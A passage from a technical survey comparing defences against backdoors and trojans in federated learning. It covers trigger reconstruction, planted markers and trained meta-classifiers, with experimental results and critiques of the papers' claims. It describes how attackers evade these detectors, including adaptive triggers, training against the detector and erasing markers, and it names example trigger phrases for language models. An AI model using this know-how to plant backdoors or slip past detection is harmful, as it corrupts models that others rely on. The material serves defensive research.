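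A threshold of 2 is rather low for a test that runs every round. As with Möllering's silhouette scores, checking ten classes at two standard deviations would flag about 20% of clean models if the mask sizes are normally distributed. In a trojaned face model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones, or 1.8%, close to the 2.3% expected from a normal distribution. Raising the threshold to 3 would flag only about 1% of clean ten-class models and would still have caught all six trojans. The true rate would probably be higher, because ten mask sizes give only a rough estimate of the spread.

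Neural Cleanse needs a complete model and some clean labelled images, both of which BaFFLe's validators have, so it could replace their test of per-class errors. It would work with secure aggregation because it can examine the global model, and it doesn't need a history of earlier models.

The main obstacle is non-IID data. A client whose pictures are nearly all of ships can't tell whether a mask also works on cars, so its search can raise false alarms, as the ARGUS nodes' own searches did. The search is also slow, taking 14.6 seconds per label on a graphics card for the face model with 1,283 labels. At that speed, ten labels would take about two and a half minutes, and longer on a phone.

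### FLIP trains the model to resist triggers

Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. They added it to some clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one pass. Backdoor accuracy fell from at least 97% to below 7% in all six models, and main-task accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, make this repair part of federated training:

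1. Each honest client reconstructs triggers from the current global model. It first searches for one mask per target label, then concentrates on pairs of classes that are far apart, because training can strengthen those the most. If it has more than five pictures of both classes in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has.
2. The client adds these triggers to its own pictures without changing the labels, and trains on them together with its ordinary pictures. The server averages all updates as usual.
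3. When the model is in use, it gives no answer if its highest probability is below a threshold. Zhang, Tao and colleagues set this at 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for two simpler datasets.

FLIP mitigates trojans but doesn't try to detect whether a model has been attacked. The server accepts every update, and the last step rejects individual inputs, not models. FLIP therefore can't serve as a validation function, though it could run alongside one. Clients store the mask sizes they find, so they could apply Neural Cleanse's outlier rule to those sizes. But if FLIP's training works, it enlarges the small masks that the rule would flag.

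### What FLIP guarantees

Zhang, Tao and colleagues call FLIP provable. Their proof covers a model with a single linear layer in a federation of one honest and one malicious client. The honest client takes one training step per round, and the server combines the two models without filtering.

For a given input, let s be the amount by which the defence changes the model's score for a label. The first theorem bounds the resulting change in the loss:

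(smallest s of any label) − (s of the label in question) ≤ change in loss ≤ (largest s of any label) − (s of the label in question)

For a backdoor input, the label is the attacker's target, so the defender wants the loss to rise. Suppose the target is "bird" and, for a car with the trigger, the defence changes the scores for "car", "truck" and "bird" by +2, −1 and −3. The loss then rises by at least −3 + 3 = 0 and at most 2 + 3 = 5.

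The second theorem gives a limit α that depends on the model and the data. If the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one by at most α at every pixel, the sum of the lower bound over all backdoor inputs is at least 0. Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that backdoor accuracy must then fall.

That conclusion is too strong. The lower bound can never be above 0, because the smallest s of any label can't exceed the target's s. The theorem's condition therefore holds only if, for every backdoor input, the target's score changes at least as unfavourably as every other label's. Even then, a higher loss might only reduce the probability of "bird" from 99% to 90%, and the model would still classify the car as a bird. For clean inputs, the theorem limits how much the loss can rise but doesn't show that the limit is small.

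The experiments are better evidence that FLIP works. In one that used MNIST digits and matched the proof's assumptions, FLIP cut backdoor accuracy from about 64% to 5% under two kinds of attack, and main-task accuracy fell by two to four points.

### How well FLIP works on larger networks

The main experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data. Each round involved ten clients, four of them malicious, and the trigger was a fixed pattern of pixels. The attackers began once the model had converged and attacked either once each or in every round:

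| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLIP | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | MNIST | 80.1% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Once each | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 96.7% | 3.2% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Once each | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Every round | MNIST | 100% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
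| Every round | Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Every round | CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives the last backdoor accuracy as 17.3%.)

FLIP is most useful against repeated attacks. When each attacker acted only once on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging, reduced backdoor accuracy to 5.8% and kept main-task accuracy at 80.0%, beating FLIP on both measures. Against repeated attacks, the trimmed mean left backdoor accuracy at 91.8%. Krum, which adopts the one update most similar to its neighbours, cut backdoor accuracy under repeated attacks on MNIST to 0.1% and reduced main-task accuracy less than FLIP did, although Zhang, Tao and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed in this setting. On CIFAR-10, however, main-task accuracy with Krum dropped to 40.3%.

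Much of FLIP's protection comes from rejecting uncertain predictions. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, the training alone reduced backdoor accuracy from 84.7% to 52.5%, and adding rejection reduced it to 22.9%. Rejection also caused about four of the six and a half points of lost main-task accuracy. Rejection was ineffective without the training, leaving backdoor accuracy at 83.1%. An application that must always give a prediction can't use rejection, so it would get only the protection from training.

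The quality of the reconstruction also matters. Against one-off attacks on CIFAR-10, training on random triggers had no effect, while training on the attacker's real trigger reduced backdoor accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 7.8% for FLIP. On MNIST, FLIP kept backdoor accuracy below 1% for triggers up to eight times as large as the smallest one tested.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues also tested attackers who reconstructed triggers in the same way as honest clients and used them in their own poisoned training. Backdoor accuracy was 0.6% on MNIST, 18.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 attack reduced main-task accuracy from 71.3% to 60.1%, which would suit an attacker who wanted to damage the model, although they call the attack ineffective.

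### FedGame scores each client

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, use the reconstructed trigger to judge individual clients. In each round, the server averages all the local models into a temporary model, which will contain the backdoor if enough of the updates do. It applies Neural Cleanse to this model to find a trigger and target label, adds the trigger to its own clean pictures and runs them through each client's model. Each client gets a "genuine score":

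score = 1 − (share of these pictures that the client's model gives the target label)

The server then discards the temporary model and averages the updates again, weighting each by its score. In this invented example it has 1,000 clean pictures:

| Client | Pictures given the target label | Score | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 90 | 0.91 | 50% |
| B, honest | 110 | 0.89 | 49% |
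| C, malicious | 980 | 0.02 | 1% |

FedGame produces weights, but adding a cut-off turns it into a validation function. For example, the server could flag any model that scores below 0.5. In the experiments, malicious clients' scores fell to almost 0 within a few rounds, so the exact cut-off would hardly have mattered.

False positives could be a problem in rounds without an attack. Even in a clean model, Neural Cleanse always finds a mask that sends nearly all pictures to one label, though the mask may be large. That mask would probably also work on many honest clients' models, since they are similar to their average, and those clients could then all score below the cut-off. To avoid this, the server should score the clients only if the mask is unusually small. Jia and colleagues report no results for FedGame without attackers.

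The FedGame experiments used ten clients, six of them malicious. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with scaled updates, backdoor accuracy was 99.9% under plain averaging, 11.8% with FedGame, and 9.7% for a model trained without an attack. Main-task accuracy was 73.9% with FedGame and 80.3% for the unattacked model. Against the split-trigger attack by Xie and colleagues, FedGame kept backdoor accuracy at 10.6%.

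The server's pictures didn't have to resemble the clients'. When the server used traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10 pictures, backdoor accuracy against scaled updates was 12.0%. This makes sense because a trojan's trigger should work on almost any picture. It is also encouraging for validators with little suitable data.

FedGame doesn't need an honest majority, and on MNIST it still worked when 80% of clients were malicious. More attackers make the backdoor in the temporary model stronger and so easier to reconstruct. A few attackers who poison gradually may be harder to detect, because averaging could make the backdoor too weak for the search to find in any one round. Jia and colleagues didn't test malicious shares below 20%.

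The attackers in the FedGame experiments adapted to the defense by using the real trigger to estimate their score before each round and choosing how much of their data to poison accordingly. When they also adjusted the trigger's pattern, backdoor accuracy rose only to 12.4%. FedGame also worked with a poor reconstruction, because the reconstructed pattern only has to separate malicious models from honest ones. Backdoor accuracy was 13.2% when the search ran for 20 steps instead of 100. But the test of different trigger sizes went no larger than 6×6 pixels, so the experiments don't show what happens if the search fails completely.

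Jia and colleagues also prove that the attacked model's parameters stay within a fixed distance of those of an unattacked one. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction), but the losses of deep networks aren't. It also assumes that poisoning changes each client's weight by only a limited amount. If the attackers poison little of their data, this limit rules out the near-zero weights that make FedGame effective.

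Like CrowdGuard and MARS, FedGame needs access to individual clients' models. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server could still reconstruct a trigger from the global model and check the mask's size, but it couldn't identify the clients responsible.

### Triggers that change during training

FLIP does less well against newer attacks. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 10% of clients malicious. FLIP kept average backdoor accuracy below 6% when the trigger was a fixed patch, but backdoor accuracy was 100% on both datasets under A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger so that the backdoor survives further training.

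Their own method, FedBAP, starts with a search like that of Neural Cleanse and, like FLIP, mitigates backdoors without reporting whether a model has one. Each client tries every target label and keeps the smallest mask that makes the model predict that label. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Each client then designs a pattern for those pixels that disturbs the model's last hidden layer as much as possible, and trains the model to label the disturbed pictures correctly. The server increases the strength of this training when the model adapts to it.

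FedBAP reduced average backdoor accuracy under A3FL to between 2% and 3%. Most of the benefit comes from the adjustable strength. In a test with a fixed patch, backdoor accuracy was 1.6% with the full method, 2.3% with random patterns and 97.3% without the adjustment. The adjustment's step size also needs tuning, and a defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which value to use. When 40% of clients used A3FL, the backdoor tended to return unless Yan and colleagues tripled the default step size, and a step size of four noticeably reduced main-task accuracy.

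The averaged mask could be more useful for detection than for training, since agreement between clients' searches suggests a real trigger, as it does in ARGUS. This test would be compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the masks. But a client's smallest mask may come from a natural weakness instead of a trojan whose target label is "bird", so clients should submit one mask per label instead of only their smallest.

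### Triggers that a small mask can't reproduce

Most tests of backdoor defences use triggers that suit this kind of search. In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly with simple, visible patches. Few tests included attackers who knew the defence. The tests of FLIP, FedGame and FedBAP all used small images and mostly small patches.

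Larger triggers make the outlier rule less reliable because the target label's mask grows until it is about as large as the others. On 32×32-pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits but 39% for faces with 1,283 labels. Wang and colleagues explain that models with more classes have larger masks for clean labels, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

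Several trojans in one model can also make the comparison fail. On traffic signs, the outlier rule became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets, although the search still found the correct triggers. If a trigger affects only one source class, the detector has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, so ten classes require 90 searches instead of ten.

The mask-and-pattern formula makes the same change to every picture, so it can't represent triggers that change each picture differently. FLIP covers only fixed patches, and Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such searches miss triggers like a change of artistic style. FedGame worked equally well with their improved search, but only against pixel patterns.

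Trigger reconstruction is also poorly suited to semantic backdoors, though for a different reason. To imitate the striped-wall backdoor, a mask would have to paint stripes behind each car, which would cover much of the picture, and the same mask would not change how the model classifies a frog. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about backdoors that target a few specific pictures, which have no trigger to reconstruct. A defender who also wants to detect semantic backdoors would therefore have to run a validation function based on trigger reconstruction alongside BaFFLe's test.

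Text triggers are harder to search for than image triggers because a search can't change one word into another in small steps, as it can with pixel values. Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 50,000 one-token triggers but 125 trillion three-token ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, in experiments on language models, several existing methods sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on "Tell me seriously". Its own method, which searches over discrete tokens, did far better on both.

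*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers, then trains the suspect model to resist them, much as FLIP does with images. The triggers it was tested on included a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure, so the method isn't limited to fixed phrases. But the language model has 70 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so in a federation of phones the server would have to run it.

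## Planting a marker and checking what training does to it

Searching for a trigger works only if the search can represent the trigger the attacker chose. A server can avoid the search by planting a marker, a known change to the global model, before it sends the model out, then checking what each client's training has done to the marker. The server knows what to measure because it planted the marker. The method works if training in a backdoor changes the marker differently from honest training.

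### How one backdoor preserves another

Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, began with two backdoors in a centrally trained CIFAR-10 model. They planted a striped-wall backdoor, stopped, and then planted a pixel-pattern backdoor with the same target label. The striped-wall backdoor survived much better than it did under ordinary training, which soon erased it.

Li and Dai's explanation is that backdoor inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the honest examples of the target label. A car in front of a striped wall, for example, looks nothing like the real birds in the training data. Labelling it "bird" teaches the model to associate that label with unusual inputs, and a second backdoor with the same label reinforces this association even though its trigger is different. Honest training gradually weakens it because the honest data contains only ordinary birds. They have no theory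 of why this happens, and they warn that it may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

At first they could hardly see the effect because of batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network using running averages of their mean and variance. These averages follow whatever data the model trained on last, so after the pixel-pattern training they no longer suited the striped-wall pictures. The effect appeared when Li and Dai put back the averages from before the second backdoor. (An attacker who plants a backdoor with out-of-distribution data shifts these averages too, as *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) describes.)

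### A round of BackdoorIndicator

In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless task in place of the first backdoor:

1. The server collects pictures that don't belong to any of the model's classes. For a CIFAR-10 model, Li and Dai used 800 pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Each picture gets a random label from the model's own ten, so a mushroom might become a "truck".
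2. The server trains the global model on these pictures, with a penalty for moving its parameters far. It saves the new batch-normalisation averages, restores the old ones and sends the model to the clients.
3. The clients train and return their local models as usual.
4. The server puts the saved averages into each local model and runs the planted pictures through it.

The server then calculates a share for each label y:

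share(y) = planted pictures with label y that still get label y / all planted pictures with label y

The client's score is the highest of these shares. The server rejects any model that scores at least 95% on CIFAR-10 or 85% on CIFAR-100. With 800 pictures and ten labels, each label has about 80. A model that still labels 78 of 80 planted birds "bird" scores 97.5%, so the server rejects it even if it has forgotten all the other labels.

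The server doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. Any unusual input with the attacker's target label should help preserve the planted pictures with that label, and the planted pictures cover every label. The label with the highest share is a good guess at the attacker's target.

### Detection by type of backdoor

Li and Dai tested the method with 100 clients, ten per round, and very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2). One malicious client took part in every round for 250 rounds. They tried four ways of training the backdoor and three starting points, which makes 12 settings for each type of backdoor. These are the averages over the 12 settings on CIFAR-10:

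| Backdoor | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, BackdoorIndicator | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wall | 57% | 8% | 71% | 24% |
| Pixel pattern | 67% | 15% | 85% | 23% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 77% | 20% | 70% | 26% |
| Rare natural inputs | 53% | 18% | 64% | 24% |

One test with one threshold therefore detected both semantic backdoors and trojans, including a noise trigger that covers the whole picture and would be hard to reconstruct with a small mask. Pixel patterns were the easiest to detect. BackdoorIndicator did worst on the striped wall early in training, flagging only 17% of the malicious updates when the attacker used Chameleon, a method that adjusts how the network represents backdoor pictures to make the backdoor last longer.

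The five baselines did much worse. FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates resemble one another, flagged 60% of malicious updates for pixel patterns and 25–36% for the other types. It also flagged nearly half of the honest updates, so for every type except pixel patterns it was more likely to flag an honest update than a malicious one. None of the other four baselines flagged more than 11% of malicious updates in any setting.

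One of those four, FLAME, often made the backdoor stronger. It removed about 44% of honest updates and almost no malicious ones. If one of ten updates in a round is malicious and the server removes four honest ones, the attacker's weight in the average rises from a tenth to a sixth.

BackdoorIndicator removes about two of the nine honest updates in each round. This lowered main-task accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.4 percentage points compared with no defence. However, an overall average doesn't show whether the server keeps rejecting the same unusual clients, whose data the model may need most.

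The planted pictures don't have to resemble the clients' pictures, but false positives increase if they differ too much. In a shorter test, Li and Dai wrongly flagged 22% of honest updates with CIFAR-100 pictures, 32% with handwritten characters and 41% with random noise. Detection was at least 90% in all three cases. The server has little work to do, since 200 pictures did about as well as 800, and ten training steps about as well as 200.

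### Longer attacks and outside tests

A client that trains hard enough can erase the planted task even if its model contains a backdoor. Li and Dai tested an attacker who tried to do this by training on honest data first. BackdoorIndicator flagged only 53% of the malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy reached 39%. Erasing the task takes a large update, so limiting the size of each update raised detection to 75% and cut backdoor accuracy to 10%.

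Even a high detection rate may not be enough if the attack goes on for long. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, who include both designers of BackdoorIndicator, ran attacks lasting 600 rounds from an early stage of training. They used a version that also limits the size of updates. Three ways of training each backdoor gave these ranges of backdoor accuracy:

| Backdoor | No defence | BackdoorIndicator |
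|---|---|---|
| Striped wall | 63–65% | 44–52% |
| Faint noise | 79% | 41–47% |
| Rare natural inputs | 52–70% | 11–19% |
| Pixel pattern that works on one source class | 95–97% | 1–2% |

BackdoorIndicator almost eliminated the pixel-pattern backdoor but did little against the striped-wall backdoor, which it had stopped completely in seven of the 12 shorter settings. According to Dai and colleagues, it misses many poisoned updates early in training, and their effects accumulate. They conclude that it's unrealistic to expect a server to catch every poisoned update. TrojanDam trains the global model on outside pictures each round, to occupy the spare neurons that a backdoor would use. It kept backdoor accuracy below 23% for all four backdoor types, but it isn't a validation function because it doesn't classify models as clean or poisoned.

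BackdoorIndicator did much worse in an independent benchmark by Dao and colleagues. It found 67% to 100% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but only 11% to 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. These figures cover only rounds with at least one attacker. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients selected per round, about 15% of the clients in such rounds are malicious, so flagging every update would have been right about 15% of the time.

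BackdoorIndicator must have rejected nearly every honest client in these tests. For the fixed pixel pattern, it also accepted a third of the malicious updates, so most of the few updates it accepted were probably malicious. This would explain why backdoor accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Its better results in the benchmark, such as 2.1% against the split-trigger attack, are hard to attribute to detection, because a server that rejects almost every update hardly changes its model.

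Dao and colleagues don't explain the false positives. Honest training in their setup may have changed the model too little to erase the planted task, in which case the server would need a different threshold.

### Why honest clients can look suspicious

A classifier has to give every picture some label, and it often gives unfamiliar pictures the same label with high confidence. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, argue that this bias causes many of BackdoorIndicator's false positives. Suppose a client's own pictures are mostly ships, and its model labels nearly everything unfamiliar "ship". It will then get nearly all the planted ships right, although it has forgotten the planted task. An invented example with 80 planted pictures per label shows the problem:

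| | Honest, balanced data | Honest, mostly ships | Malicious, target "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted birds still labelled "bird" | 44 | 1 | 79 |
| Planted ships still labelled "ship" | 41 | 78 | 2 |
| Highest share for any label | 55% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Li, Gu and colleagues looked for this bias in CIFAR-10 clients with uneven data, using handwritten characters as the outside pictures. Some honest clients approached or exceeded the 95% threshold for some label even when the server had planted nothing. Planting the task pushed more labels towards the threshold. It also made a client's dominant label change from round to round, probably because BackdoorIndicator gives similar pictures different random labels.

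The malicious client, too, scored highly for its target label when the server had planted nothing. This suggests that BackdoorIndicator measures more than whether a backdoor has preserved the planted task. It may also detect that the model gives unfamiliar pictures the same label, which either a backdoor or an unbalanced dataset can cause.

### Coward's marker and the collision effect

Coward uses the opposite effect, which occurs when two backdoors have different target labels. Li, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the picture, then a second one triggered by a pixel pattern, with a different target label. As the model learned the second backdoor, the first faded much faster than under ordinary training, an effect they call a collision.

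The preserving effect and the collision effect are compatible. In both cases, the second backdoor teaches the model which label to give unusual inputs. This reinforces the first backdoor if both backdoors use the same label and overwrites it if their labels differ.

Coward's marker is itself a small trojan. For a CIFAR-10 model, the server takes 1,000 pictures of handwritten characters and trains the model on two tasks at once:

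- Each class of character gets one fixed label. For example, every 0 is an "aeroplane" and every 1 is a "car". This avoids the random labels that seem to make BackdoorIndicator's bias worse.
- The server warps copies of 200 of the pictures and labels them all "ship".

As in BackdoorIndicator, the server penalises large changes to the model and swaps the batch-normalisation averages. When a client returns its model, the server measures the share of warped pictures that the model still labels "ship" and rejects the model if that share is below 5%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients scored close to 0% and honest ones mostly above 50%, so the exact threshold mattered little for detection. With a threshold of 20%, the server still caught every malicious update, but false positives rose to 14%.

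The client whose data is mostly ships now passes easily, because its bias favours the marker's label. A bias towards another label could still cause a false positive, but only if it overrides the marker. In one published example, an honest model gave most of the unwarped characters one of two labels, but "ship" was still the most common label for the warped ones.

### The two methods in the same setting

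Li and colleagues compared the methods with one malicious client and a pixel pattern:

| Dataset | Dirichlet parameter | BackdoorIndicator: malicious flagged | BackdoorIndicator: honest flagged | Coward: malicious flagged | Coward: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0% | 31.0% | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0% | 47.0% | 98.0% | 2.9% |
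| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0% | 43.6% | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten characters | 0.9 | 99.0% | 57.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Handwritten characters | 0.3 | 96.0% | 45.6% | 98.0% | 8.3% |

A lower parameter means more uneven data. Coward had far fewer false positives than BackdoorIndicator throughout, but they increased on every dataset as the data became more uneven. BackdoorIndicator's false positives increased on CIFAR-10 but decreased on the other two datasets, so uneven data can't be the whole reason it flags so many honest clients.

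The choice of outside pictures explains part of the gap. For the two CIFAR datasets, both methods used handwritten characters, which Li and Dai had already found to work poorly for BackdoorIndicator. When Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 pictures to protect a CIFAR-10 model, BackdoorIndicator flagged 14.2% of honest updates and Coward flagged 6.7%. With random noise instead, the rates were 57.4% and 12.7%.

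Coward also worked for different types of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.5% of malicious updates for a pixel pattern (with a 7.3% false-positive rate), 99.5% for faint noise (6.8%) and 98.0% for a semantic backdoor (11.9%).

Coward didn't always keep the backdoor out better than BackdoorIndicator. Against Chameleon with a noise trigger, Coward caught more malicious updates (94.5% compared with 87.0%), but backdoor accuracy was 26.1% with Coward and 8.4% with BackdoorIndicator. Against Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, BackdoorIndicator caught only 52.5% of malicious updates and backdoor accuracy reached 79.1%, compared with 99.5% and 4.1% for Coward.

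Neither method needs an honest majority, because the server tests each model separately. When 70% of the clients in each round were malicious and shared one goal, Coward caught all of them and BackdoorIndicator caught at least 98.8%. When the attackers planted different backdoors, detection fell to 86.2% for Coward and 81.3% for BackdoorIndicator. Li and colleagues write that Coward's detection rate consistently stays above 99% with several attackers, but their own results contradict this.

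### What the server has to assume

Coward should fail if the attacker's target label matches the marker's, because the two backdoors would then preserve each other. Li and colleagues tested nine marker labels against an attacker whose target was the tenth, but they don't report a test with matching labels. Changing the marker's label at random each round would prevent a permanent match, but with ten classes the labels would still match in about one round in ten. The Chameleon result shows that missing even one update in 18 can leave a partly working backdoor. BackdoorIndicator doesn't have this problem because it plants every label.

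Both methods also depend on secrecy. Li and Dai argue that an attacker can't tune its model to pass BackdoorIndicator because only the server has the planted pictures. But the attacker who trained on honest data first didn't need those pictures. It only had to know that further training would erase the task.

Li and colleagues tested Coward against an attacker who tried to imitate the marker by guessing its label. When the attacker made a new guess every round, detection fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the global model's backdoor accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 22.9%. The imitation collided with the attacker's own backdoor and weakened it. Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could recover the marker from the model instead of guessing.

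Data for these methods is easier to get than for those that need clean pictures like the clients' own, because the outside pictures can come from a public dataset. But the server must test each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. The server could instead check whether the marker is still present in the combined model. A model-replacement attack would probably erase the marker, but a gradual attack might not, because the attacker's update would be only one of ten in the average. Neither Li and Dai nor Li and colleagues tried checking the combined model.

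This check would fit BaFFLe's definition of a validation function, but the server would have to run it alone, because clients would need the planted pictures to run it and some clients may be malicious.

A server that uses Coward should also remove the marker before anyone uses the model. Li and colleagues expect the marker to carry over partly from handwritten characters to images like the clients', so the model might label a warped photograph of a car "ship".

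## Training a detector on examples of backdoored models

The detectors described so far apply rules that researchers worked out by hand, such as rejecting a model if a planted marker has disappeared. A designer can instead build many clean and backdoored models, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The designer can then tune the classifier to detect a new type of backdoor by adding examples of it to the training set.

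### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed such a detector for someone who obtains a trained model from a stranger and wants to check it before use. This person has a little clean data for the same task, but not the data that the model was trained on. The method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), works as follows:

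1. Train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 trojaned ones on the small dataset. Xu and colleagues call these shadow models.
2. Run ten inputs, called queries, through each shadow model and join its outputs into one list. With ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
3. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to tell from this list whether a model has a trojan. Adjust the queries at the same time, so that they draw out the differences between clean and trojaned models.

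The third step matters because clean and backdoored models behave alike on most inputs. The queries start as random noise, and training changes them into inputs on which the two kinds of model give different outputs. Training the queries requires gradients from the shadow models, but the model under test only has to process ten inputs.

Each trojaned shadow model gets its own trigger, which changes a picture like this:

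new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × ((1 − α) × t + α × old pixel)

The mask m sets where the trigger goes, t sets its colours and α sets its transparency. Neural Cleanse uses the same formula in its search, but without transparency. Xu and colleagues chose m, t and α at random, along with the target label and the share of training data to poison. For images, about 80% of the triggers were squares two to five pixels wide, and the rest covered the whole picture faintly.

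The shadow models don't have to be very accurate. For CIFAR-10, the defender had only 1,000 training images (2% of the total), and the clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

Xu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. MNTD's AUC averaged 97% across nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 92% for small patches and 95% for faint triggers, compared with 54% and 57% for Neural Cleanse. The trojaned examples were necessary, because a version of MNTD trained only on clean models did no better than guessing on some tasks.

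Preparing the detector for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card. It then checked a model in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

Because MNTD uses only a model's outputs, a server could run it on the global model without breaking secure aggregation. But Xu and colleagues tested it on finished models, and a global model changes throughout training. A detector built from examples of fully trained models may not work well on a model early in training, so the server might have to build new shadow models several times.

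### Attacks missing from the examples

The main risk is that the classifier learns to recognise the triggers in its examples instead of something that all trojans share. Xu and colleagues tested for this by changing one condition at a time. The first four rows are for CIFAR-10:

| Difference from the training examples | AUC |
|---|---|
| Larger trigger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark | 89–98% |
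| A different wrong label for each class instead of one target label | 99% |
| Trojans planted by methods other than poisoning the training data | 93–99% |
| Shadow models trained on pictures from another dataset | 83–94% |
| An architecture that none of the shadow models had (cats and dogs) | 81–90% |

The detector did about as well on unfamiliar triggers as on familiar ones, where it scored 92% and 95%. Unfamiliar architectures seem harder, but for that test Xu and colleagues trained only 64 shadow models per architecture and evaluated the detector on only 32 models at a time.

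All the unfamiliar triggers were still fixed patterns added to every picture in the same way. The formula can't produce a semantic backdoor such as the striped wall. A designer could add semantic backdoors to the examples by relabelling natural pictures that share a feature, but would have to guess which kinds of feature an attacker might choose. Xu and colleagues didn't try this.

An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can add the detector's score to the training loss, much as in constrain-and-scale. In tests, this attacker always escaped detection. To counter this, the defender can give the meta-classifier random parameters, keep them secret and tune only the queries. The attacker can then train only against a random meta-classifier of its own. Under this attack, the detector's AUC averaged 89%, with a low of 76% for faint triggers on CIFAR-10.

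In federated learning, the server would have to run MNTD itself. If it sent the detector to a panel of validators, as BaFFLe does with its test, any malicious client on the panel could train its model to evade the detector.

### Clients that build the examples

Sundar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems*, have the clients build the examples during training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that makes fake data and a discriminator that learns to recognise them. Designers usually want the generator, but here the server wants the discriminator, and clients play the part of the generator. Each round works as follows:

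1. The server picks two groups of clients of equal size. One group trains the global model as usual.
2. Each client in the other group receives a trigger's size, shape, colour and position, and a target label. It plants this trojan in its local model and returns the result.
3. The server checks that the trojan works, using a few clean pictures of its own. For CIFAR-10, the model must give the target label a probability below 0.3 without the trigger and above 0.4 with it. The server discards models that fail.
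4. The server adds the remaining models to its backdoored examples and the first group's updates to its clean examples, then trains the discriminator on both.
5. The discriminator estimates the probability that each update from the first group is clean. The server multiplies the update by this probability before averaging.

An update that the discriminator rates as 95% likely to be backdoored keeps 5% of its size. Adding a cut-off would turn the discriminator into a validation function for local models, but it needs access to individual updates, so it can't work with secure aggregation. If the discriminator does badly on some kind of trigger, the server requests more examples of that kind from other clients.

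The clean examples are a weak point because a malicious client in the first group can submit a backdoored update, which the server then labels clean. To limit the damage, the server alters half of the updates it labels clean, pulling each parameter's extreme values towards those of other clients. (The published formula instead rescales values to between 0 and 1, which is probably a mistake.) On CIFAR-10, this alteration cut the backdoor accuracy of malicious local models from 80–90% to below 35%. Sundar and colleagues argue that the mislabelled examples left unaltered are too few to matter. That is plausible when 10% of clients are malicious, as in their experiments, but their threat model allows almost 50%.

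They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, each with pictures from five classes, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, among 100. The CelebA model had to recognise whether a person was smiling. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| FoolsGold, the best of four older defences | 37.1% | 78.3% |
| Discriminator | 2.1% | 86.9% |

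Backdoor accuracy stayed below 8% in every round on both datasets according to the paper's results section, but below 5% according to its conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator's precision (the share of flagged models that were backdoored) rose from just above 60% in round 10 to about 98% by round 90. On CelebA, it took about 120 rounds to reach 100%.

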